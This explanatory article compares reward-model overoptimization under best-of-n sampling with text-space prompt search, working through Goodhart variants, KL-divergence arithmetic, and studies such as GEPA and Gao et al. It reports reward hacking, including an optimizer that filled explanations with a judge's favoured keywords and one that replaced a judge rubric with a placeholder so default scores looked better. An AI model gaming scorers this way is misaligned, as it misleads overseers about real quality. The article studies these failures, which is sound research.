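# Optimization pressure in prompt and context search, compared with best-of-n overoptimization of reward models

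## Two ways of optimizing against an imperfect scorer

Developers often improve a language model system by generating several alternatives, scoring each automatically and keeping the one with the highest score. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer is correct or useful, and the two never agree completely. Selection therefore favours both good alternatives and those the scorer overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer) picks one answer out of n. As selection grew stronger, quality first rose and then fell along a predictable curve. Developers now run similar searches over prompts, instructions and the notes that agents carry from task to task. It is less clear whether quality follows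 the same curve in these searches, or whether a small search is safe.

Consider a language model that reviews contract clauses and explains what is wrong with each. A second model, the judge, scores how well each explanation matches one written by a human reviewer. Suppose the judge gives too much weight to certain keywords.

One way to use this judge is to draw 16 explanations of the same clause and return the one with the highest score. If a few of them contain the keywords, one of those will probably score highest, perhaps above a sounder explanation without the keywords. The process starts over with 16 new explanations for the next clause.

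Another way is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every clause, until the scores stop rising. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a production case in which an optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is a single incident, and the test suites were small (9 to 100 cases), but re-running an unchanged suite typically moved a result by one case at most, far too little to explain the rise.

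### Scores and what they stand for

A scorer, such as a reward model, language-model judge, test suite or metric, assigns the number that a search maximises. That number is the proxy score, and the true score is the quality it should measure. Researchers cannot observe the true score directly, so they estimate it with an independent evaluation, such as expert review or tests not used in the search. Wahi (2026) compares weight training, answer selection and prompt search in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and recommends that each study state what its independent evaluation measures.

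The scorer includes the code around the judge. In the production report, Wahi describes an optimizer that replaced a code-quality judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation code silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. Human ratings were closer to a flat 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the placeholder prompt.

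*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between proxy and true score to compression. A scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. Scoring errors matter only when they change the ranking of the answers. If a judge adds two points to every answer, for example, selection still finds the best one.

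The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

Overoptimization refers more narrowly to the part of a search in which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls. The keyword prompt does not quite qualify, because precision stayed flat. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes the same distinction between a weak form of the law, in which further optimization does not help the true goal, and a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

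*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail. In regressional failure, selecting by an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise between it and the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In extremal failure, selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when winds are too strong for the instrument measuring them. In causal failure, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them instead of teaching. In adversarial failure, another party has its own goals. Rat catchers in colonial Hanoi, for example, were paid a bounty per tail, so they cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

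### Random error and systematic error

A score can contain random error and systematic error. Random error varies between scoring runs or samples of tasks. For example, the judge may score too high on one run, or the test clauses may happen to suit the prompt. Averaging over more runs and more tasks reduces this error. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction whenever the same kind of answer appears, and further scoring by the same judge does not remove it.

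Wahi's code-quality judge provides examples of systematic error. It scored a service that never released allocated memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It also described code as defensive when that code silently discarded every error. Wahi calls such leniency "not noise but a consistent direction of error".

A small model from Gao and colleagues shows how much damage random error can do by itself. Let the proxy score equal the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. As the proxy score rises, the expected true score rises with it, by the fraction

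Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average one point better on the true score. The true gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but it never becomes a loss. The true score can therefore fall as the proxy rises only if the noise has a different distribution or there are errors of another kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimization can become counterproductive when the discrepancy between goal and measure has a long tail, so that very large errors are not negligibly rare. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal mechanism to account for most of the decline in their experiments, because selection favours answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

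### Measuring a change in behaviour

Researchers also need to measure how far a search has moved a model from its original answers, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each possible answer's new probability divided by its old one. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A value of zero means no change.

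Sort the contract reviewer's explanations into two outcomes, with keywords and without, and suppose that 10% originally contain them. If some change raises that share to 50%, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51 nats.

If the share rises to 90%, the divergence is about 1.76 nats.

KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not in which direction. In a comparison of methods, Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but the scorer wrongly rewards the second. Shifting the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% gives a KL divergence of 0.280 nats and makes the overrated output less common. Shifting them to roughly 33%, 40% and 27% gives only 0.013 nats but makes it more common. Gao and colleagues likewise warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

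### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n independent answers to one input from a fixed model, computes the proxy score of each, and returns the answer with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents this procedure as an algorithm.

In the contract example, suppose the judge always ranks explanations with the keywords above those without. Best-of-16 then returns one with keywords unless all 16 lack them, which happens with probability 0.9^16, or 18.5%. The share of keyword explanations rises from 10% to 81.5%, a divergence of about 1.42 nats on the two-outcome calculation. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that, whatever the scorer, the divergence cannot exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. This limit rises slowly with n. Using the same formula, Gao and colleagues get about 6 nats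 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

Best-of-n only returns answers that the original model produced, so it seldom finds a flaw in the scorer that the model seldom triggers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for 14 families of empty or formulaic answers that can fool judges, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:". A small model produced them 19 times in 174,760 answers. At that rate, about one in every 575 sets of 16 draws would contain such an answer.

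Lyu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and planted the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data to make them common enough to matter. They predicted which pattern training would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each one by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs that showed exploitation, while the pattern the judge accepted most readily was exploited first in only six. The same product should matter for best-of-n, which cannot select a flaw that never appears among the samples.

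### Text-space search

Text-space search improves a system by changing the text its model reads, while the weights stay fixed. It runs as a loop:

1. Propose. A proposer, usually another language model, reads the current text, often together with recent failures and the scorer's comments, and writes a revision.
2. Score. The system works through a selection set of tasks with the revised text in place, and the scorer marks the results.
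3. Keep. The search retains the revision if its score is good enough, and starts the next round from whatever it has kept.

Searches differ in their rule for keeping a revision. Wahi's production system kept one only if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a stricter rule in a search over GPU programs, where a new candidate must score higher than the incumbent. A final check uses a configuration held out from the search.

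Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a loop of this kind on short Python programs instead of prompts. Each run had 12 rounds of eight candidates, and the best two from each round seeded the next. Gozel calls this best-of-N selection, but carrying the winners forward makes it a propose-score-keep loop. Half of the proxy score came from visible tests and half from a widely used judge configuration. On a task of merging number intervals, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged intervals that do not touch, and the judge's written verdict quoted the faulty condition as a reason for full marks. With a smaller judge model on the same task, only four of 96 candidates scored that high and failed the hidden tests, so the error depended on the combination of judge and task.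 The gap between score and correctness was already present in the first round, before any winners had seeded new candidates.

### What a chosen text leaves behind

Best-of-n chooses separately for each input and carries nothing over to the next. With 1,000 clauses, best-of-16 makes 1,000 choices, and an overrated explanation that wins one of them does not affect the rest. A search that scores 16 prompts makes one choice, which applies to all 1,000 clauses. Agent memory also carries earlier choices into later work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) separates state that disappears when a run ends from state that persists into later runs, such as a library of reusable routines or a condensed summary of past work. Persistence also has an advantage, because a developer can read a prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. But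 reading a prompt does not reliably show how the model will behave under it.

The draws in best-of-n are also independent, so the scores of the first fifteen explanations don't affect the sixteenth. Prompt rewrites build on earlier results, so a phrase that raised the score in round two can still be in the prompt in round ten, along with similar phrases added since. A rewrite can also make a behaviour common in one step. An instruction to begin every explanation with the keywords might raise the share that do so from 10% to nearly 100%, whereas best-of-n selection approaches that share only as n grows.

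Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence grew roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning without a penalty, because each step started from the model produced by the previous one. Prompt rewriting also builds each step on the last, but it changes no weights, and we can't infer from this analogy alone how fast its effects accumulate.

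### Three things a budget might bound

The budget of a text-space search may count scored candidates, rounds of rewriting, or groups of attempts at one task that the system compares to extract a lesson. Whether such a number limits the damage from an imperfect scorer depends on which of three questions one asks:

- Does the budget bound the change in the model's behaviour? For best-of-n, the number of draws does so by formula. A limit on prompt edits has no such formula behind it, since one added line can alter most answers and a long addition may alter few.
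- Does it bound the luck in the winning score? The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of its owner, much as the winning bid at an auction tends to exceed what the item is worth. Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n in these terms, and a prompt that wins on a small selection set has the same problem.
- Does it bound the exploitation of the scorer's systematic errors? Fresh tasks can expose luck, but they cannot expose a flaw that the same judge repeats on every task. The keyword prompt might well have passed 80% of explanations on new clauses too.

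## How true quality rises and falls under best-of-n

Best-of-n is easier to study than most forms of optimization because researchers can easily calculate how far n draws can move a model from its original answers, and plot the true score against that distance. Where the curve peaks depends heavily on the scorer.

### The distance covered by n draws

Rank every answer that the model might give to one input by its proxy score, and let u be an answer's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

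n × u^(n − 1)

With n = 16, this density is 16 at the very top of the ranking and almost zero in the middle.

The density for a single draw is 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is simply the average logarithm of the winner's density:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

For the winner of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The table lists this value and its square root, d, for four sizes of n. Gao and colleagues use d to measure distance. The last column shows n/(n + 1), the highest possible probability that the winner outscores one fresh draw from the original model.

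| n | KL divergence (nats) | d = √KL | Highest win rate on the proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

By n = 16 the win rate is already close to its maximum, while the divergence keeps growing slowly with every increase in n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as an equality, is an upper bound. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, and the scorer prefers yes. Best-of-n can at most make yes certain, however large n is, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and continues to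 grow with n.

The error in the formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is correct to within 0.0005 nats at n = 16. With the same δ, the bound rises to about 2 nats at n = 1,000. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula suits them better than it suits labels or short replies.

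Ties in the proxy score also reduce the divergence. The contract reviewer diverged by 1.42 nats under best-of-16 because its judge only separated explanations with keywords from those without. If the judge also ranked the explanations within each group, the divergence would approach 1.84 nats.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring the true score at many values of n would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from GPT-3 models and set aside 10% of the pairs as a test set. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. In the main experiments, they used each proxy to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model and recorded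 the gold score of the selected answers. On this scale, the 1.2-billion-parameter model's average answer without selection scores zero.

For best-of-n, the results followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gold score. The coefficient α sets how steeply the curve rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at

d = α/(2β),

so the peak lies at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) and has a height of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula this is the position of the maximum.) For large n, the corresponding number of draws is roughly e^(KL + 1).

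For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. The score is 0.67 at n = 4, 0.99 at n = 16, 1.25 at n = 1,000 and 1.16 at n = 60,000. Most of the gain comes from the first few draws, and the score falls only slightly even far past the peak. It would return to zero only after about 200 billion draws.

Where the peak falls is very sensitive to β. Doubling β from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the peak from 1,400 draws to 12, while halving β to 0.1 moves it to about 200 billion. A value of n that is safe with one scorer can therefore be far too high with another, and the only way to tell is by measuring the true score.

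Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several alternatives on data up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the results well when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. Predicting new results is stronger evidence than fitting existing data, although the new runs extended the tested range only from about 6 to 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises roughly in proportion to d but bends slightly.

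The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions. One example from Gao and colleagues is a riddle about something that is full of holes but holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, while the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, and the experiment did not measure any such disagreement between the gold model and people.

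### Effects of the scorer, its data and the model

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. β fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a steady improvement in robustness to unfamiliar answers. They link α to the part of the proxy gain lost to noise through regression to the mean.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

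The size of the model that produced the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold scores for both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly identical. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this result is based on two model sizes.

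### Reinforcement learning and direct training

Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy. Here the gold score followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

This curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the starting point.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. At the same divergence, a model trained by reinforcement learning might still be improving while best-of-n had already passed its peak. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and then peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score was still the better common scale,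 and every text-space search records it.

Developers often penalize KL divergence during training. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another remedy is to update the reward model with fresh feedback during training. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they calculated its effect by assuming that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would then add βd ln k to the final score, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. A survey by Wang and colleagues also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

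The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these algorithms on summarization, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With looser limits on this movement, many runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

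The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a peak more firmly than they support either formula.

In this case, the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was more resistant. This may still be consistent with the earlier finding, because in direct alignment the same network both represents the preferences and produces the answers, so a larger model also means a larger scorer.

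### A rerun with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with more recent models and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They begin with a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If selection moves the model by K nats, the expected gain in true score is at most

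K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, and the limit becomes σ√(2K). A perfect scorer nearly reaches it. With σ = 1, for example, the limit for best-of-16 is 1.92 and the actual gain is 1.77. This square root also matches the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where the gold score rises in proportion to d.

The training data impose a second limit. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and it provides no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, the two limits combine to

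gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further selection cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it, but slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by 37%.

The theory explains the rise in true quality and its ceiling, but not the fall. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true score given the comparisons, so selecting on it never reduces the expected true score. Real reward models are worse estimates than this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related model and reaches a more pessimistic result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. When information about the true objective is limited, a proxy can improve performance while an agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, but a capable enough agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe.

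Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. This peak rose in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

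These results describe how high true quality peaks. They confirm that better-informed scorers allow more optimization, but they do not establish a value of n that is safe in all cases.

### How often the curve can turn

A single peak might be mathematically necessary, or it might reflect the scorers that researchers happened to test. Khalaf and colleagues use a theorem to argue that, as n grows, the expected true score either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The score could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

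The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true score, which is too general. Suppose that true scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy matches them exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the proxy score it above every answer without the phrase, whatever its quality. The selected answer's expected true score is about 1.7 at n = 16 and 2.3 at n = 100. At n = 3,000, about three answers contain the phrase, one of them is usually selected, and the expected true score is only 0.9. At n = 60,000, about 60 answers contain the phrase. The proxy picks the best of those 60, so the expected true score rises back to 2.3.

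This curve turns twice, even when extreme scores are capped and a constant is added to meet the theorem's conditions. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true score, plotted against the proxy percentile, turns at most once. A scorer with a few rare but severe flaws may not meet this condition.

Khalaf and colleagues also derive an equation for the peak. If r(u) is the average true score of answers at proxy percentile u, best-of-n peaks at the value of n for which

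∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n − 1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor (1 + n ln u) is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/n). A small increase in n therefore shifts probability towards the top 6% of answers at n = 16, and towards the top 0.1% at n = 1,000. Whether more draws help depends on how good those top answers really are compared with the ones just below them. An evaluation of typical answers reveals little about this.

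Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This claim is compatible with HedgeTune, because the algorithm needs true scores for the answers that strong selection would favour, and those scores are often expensive to obtain.

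Developers can also make the selection less aggressive, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The best value between these extremes is the one at which proxy and true score are no longer correlated among the selected answers. A second method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and needs only one setting, the average number of draws.

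In a controlled test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy match the true score except among the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on preference data with simulated disagreement between annotators. Where the true score rose and then fell, hedging by tuning λ kept it at its peak. If a proxy is wrong throughout its range, the best setting of λ gives it no weight.

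### When the largest errors dominate

Whether the true score falls at all depends partly on how often the scorer makes extremely large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as the sum of the true score and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

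When the proxy's errors are independent of the true score, the expected true score keeps rising with the proxy score if very large errors are sufficiently rare and the true score has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true score a much lighter one, an extreme proxy score almost always reflects one enormous error. The expected true score then eventually returns to the original model's average, but does not fall below it.

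When proxy scores have heavy tails, a small KL divergence offers little protection, because the average score can still rise and the entire increase may come from errors in the proxy. Suppose the probability of a proxy score above x is 1/x². A trained model that produces scores above 1,000 once in 1,000 answers, instead of once in a million, raises its average proxy score by more than 1, with a divergence of only about 0.006 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million answers, the average also rises by more than 1, and the divergence is about 0.00001 nats.

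Under best-of-n, an answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so its probability can grow at most n-fold. The first change in the example multiplies a probability by 1,000, so best-of-n would need at least 1,000 draws to make it.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the highest proxy score under best-of-n. The limit is proportional to (ln n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. At n = 1,000, this factor is 2.6 for normal-like tails (θ = 2), 6.9 for exponential tails (θ = 1) and 48 for heavier tails (θ = 0.5). The limit restricts the size of the errors that selection can favor, but it does not guarantee that the true score improves.

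Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined. They scored 30,000 random sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of the two. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best of these inputs in 1% of answers would move the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also expect that future reward models may behave differently.

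They also acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of true quality. If the proxies used by Gao and colleagues also had light tails, independent errors would not explain why the gold score fell, and this would support the extremal explanation.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that this dependence can change the outcome so much that the weight of the error's tail is not enough to predict the damage. In one of its examples, the error has a heavy tail and its size depends on the true score. Optimization drives the true score towards zero, as with the strong form of Goodhart's law, but the score falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

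Judges that score answers from 1 to 5 can be wrong by only a limited amount, so their scores have no heavy tail. They can still give the top score to a particular kind of poor answer every time, as the contract judge did with its keywords.

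## What a text search spends: candidates, iterations and rollout groups

Best-of-n has only one budget, n, which is the number of answers drawn, scored and compared for each input. In text-space search, the numbers of candidates, scores and comparisons differ. A search may score one prompt on hundreds of tasks and discard another after three. Researchers usually report the total number of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task, followed by scoring. Some instead count metric calls (uses of the scorer), which normally gives the same number.

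We therefore cannot determine the equivalent of n in best-of-n from a total of 240 rollouts alone, because it depends on how the search writes its candidates and uses their scores.

### Independent candidates and score histories

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) is the search method most similar to best-of-n. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) describes it as generating candidate instructions from demonstrations of the task. The search then scores the candidates and keeps the best one. If the proposer writes 16 instructions without seeing any scores, n is 16, and the percentile calculation for best-of-n applies to the ranking of the prompts. Scoring them all on a selection set of 100 tasks takes 1,600 rollouts, but n is still 16, because the extra tasks make each score more reliable without adding candidates.

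OPRO (Optimization by Prompting) shows the proposer its past instructions and their scores. If the proposer writes 16 prompts in four rounds of four, the last four depend on the scores of the first twelve. If prompts that mention the contract judge's keywords score well in round one, the proposer can write more of them in round two without being told why they scored well. Sixteen prompts written this way can reach higher scores than 16 written without seeing earlier scores, so the number of rounds matters as well as the number of candidates.

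MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. A language model writes the instructions, and the examples come from runs of the system that scored well. To choose which combination to test next, MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of which parts have scored well so far. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran it with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. That allows 324 combinations for a system with one prompt, and more than 100,000 for a system with two prompts if each has its own 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. The runs used between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts, so they tested only a small part of the larger spaces. The language model writes all the instructions at the start, and the scores affect only how the search combines them.

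### GEPA: reflection, screening and full validation

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), the method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, also gives the proposer a record of what went wrong. It divides the available tasks into a feedback set, which the proposer may read, and a selection set, which supplies only scores. After scoring the starting version on the whole selection set, it repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the versions kept so far.
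2. Run the parent on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set. Record its reasoning, outputs and scores, along with any written comments from the scorer.
3. Give this record to a reflection model, which rewrites one of the system's prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
5. Score each surviving version on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

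When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set. An optional merge step combines prompts from two lines of descent that improved different parts of the system.

In step 1, GEPA sometimes picks a parent other than the best version so far. For each selection task, it finds the versions with the highest score. It removes any version that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks a parent at random, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. If one prompt leads on 6 of 24 contract clauses and another leads on the other 18, the first still becomes the parent a quarter of the time.

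Searches with similar rollout budgets can make very different progress depending on how they choose which candidate to revise. Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four benchmarks, using the same loop and an 8-billion-parameter model. GEPA's rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for revising from the top four.

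If the developer supplies separate tasks for selection, the reflection model does not read them, but scores on them influence which versions it revises. According to *GEPA in depth*, from the documentation of DSPy, an open-source library that includes GEPA, the software otherwise uses the training tasks for selection as well. The reflection model then reads the same tasks that decide the winner.

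DSPy lets developers set the budget as a preset, a number of full passes over the data, or a limit on metric calls. The light, medium and heavy presets correspond to 6, 12 and 18 candidates. For an example system with two prompts and 100 tasks, these presets allow about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 metric calls. Tripling the number of candidates raises the number of calls by only 54%.

### A ledger for one run

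*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The run had a limit of 240 metric calls, with 24 selection tasks and minibatches of three. It produced seven candidates, including the starting version. The breakdown below reconstructs how the run used its calls.

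| Use | Calculation | Metric calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation of seven candidates | 7 × 24 | 168 |
| Minibatch tests for about 12 proposals | 12 × (3 for the parent + 3 for the rewrite) | 72 |
| Total | | 240 |

The first line follows from the reported figures, while the 12 proposals are inferred from the calls left over. The timing of new candidates supports this inference. They appeared at 60, 90, 120, 156, 186 and 216 calls, so they were 30 or 36 calls apart, which is the number needed for one full validation plus one or two proposals. The number of proposals could be slightly lower, because GEPA can skip the rewrite when the parent already has a perfect score on its minibatch.

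Validation took 70% of the calls. The reflection model read only the records of the parents' minibatch runs, about 36 of the 240. The winning version came from three successive rewrites of the starting prompts. Its gain on held-out tasks was less than half its gain on the selection set.

Lumer and colleagues tested the result on 500 held-out tasks. Best-of-16 on those tasks would need 8,000 scored draws, 33 times as many as the GEPA run. But best-of-16 would make 500 separate choices, each based on 16 scores, while GEPA used all 240 calls to make one choice. GEPA therefore used 15 times as many scores per choice.

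### A frozen pool with a separate validation budget

GEPA scores every surviving rewrite on the whole selection set before it can become a parent. Zhou and Cheng split the search into two stages, so a prompt can become a parent without full validation.

In the first stage, the search picks up to five parent prompts at random from the pool and runs each on 15 training tasks. It then draws five groups of three tasks from each parent's results, with at least one failure in every group. A language model diagnoses the errors in each group and revises the parent prompt. The revision enters the pool if it scores higher than its parent on those three tasks and does not duplicate an existing prompt. The search repeats these steps until the pool holds 100 prompts, including the original.

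With five parents, a round takes 75 calls to run the parents and 75 to run the revisions, and yields 25 proposals. That is six calls per proposal, the same as in GEPA. If half of the proposals passed the test, filling the pool would take about 200 proposals and 1,200 calls.

In the second stage, the search freezes the pool, scores 20 of the 100 prompts on the whole selection set and returns the best. With 300 selection tasks, this takes 6,000 calls, compared with 9,000 for the 30 full validations that Zhou and Cheng allowed GEPA. They tried two ways of choosing the 20. One takes the original prompt and 19 others at random. The other trains a small neural network to predict scores from the text of a prompt, and favours prompts with high predicted scores that differ from those already scored. Each method beat the other in five of ten comparisons. The random method beat GEPA in eight of the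 ten and the neural network method beat it in nine, although the total compute, including the construction of the pool, was not equal.

With random choice, the second stage is close to ordinary best-of-n with n = 20, since the selection scores cannot change what is in the pool. But the first stage already filters the prompts somewhat, because 99 of them had to pass a test on three tasks.

That test is weak. Suppose a revision has no effect and the model solves each task half the time, independently on every attempt. If the parent failed at least one of the three tasks, the revision still outscores it 39% of the time. The pool may therefore contain many prompts that are no better than their parents. A consistent bias in the scorer also affects which prompts enter the pool, long before the 20 full validations begin.

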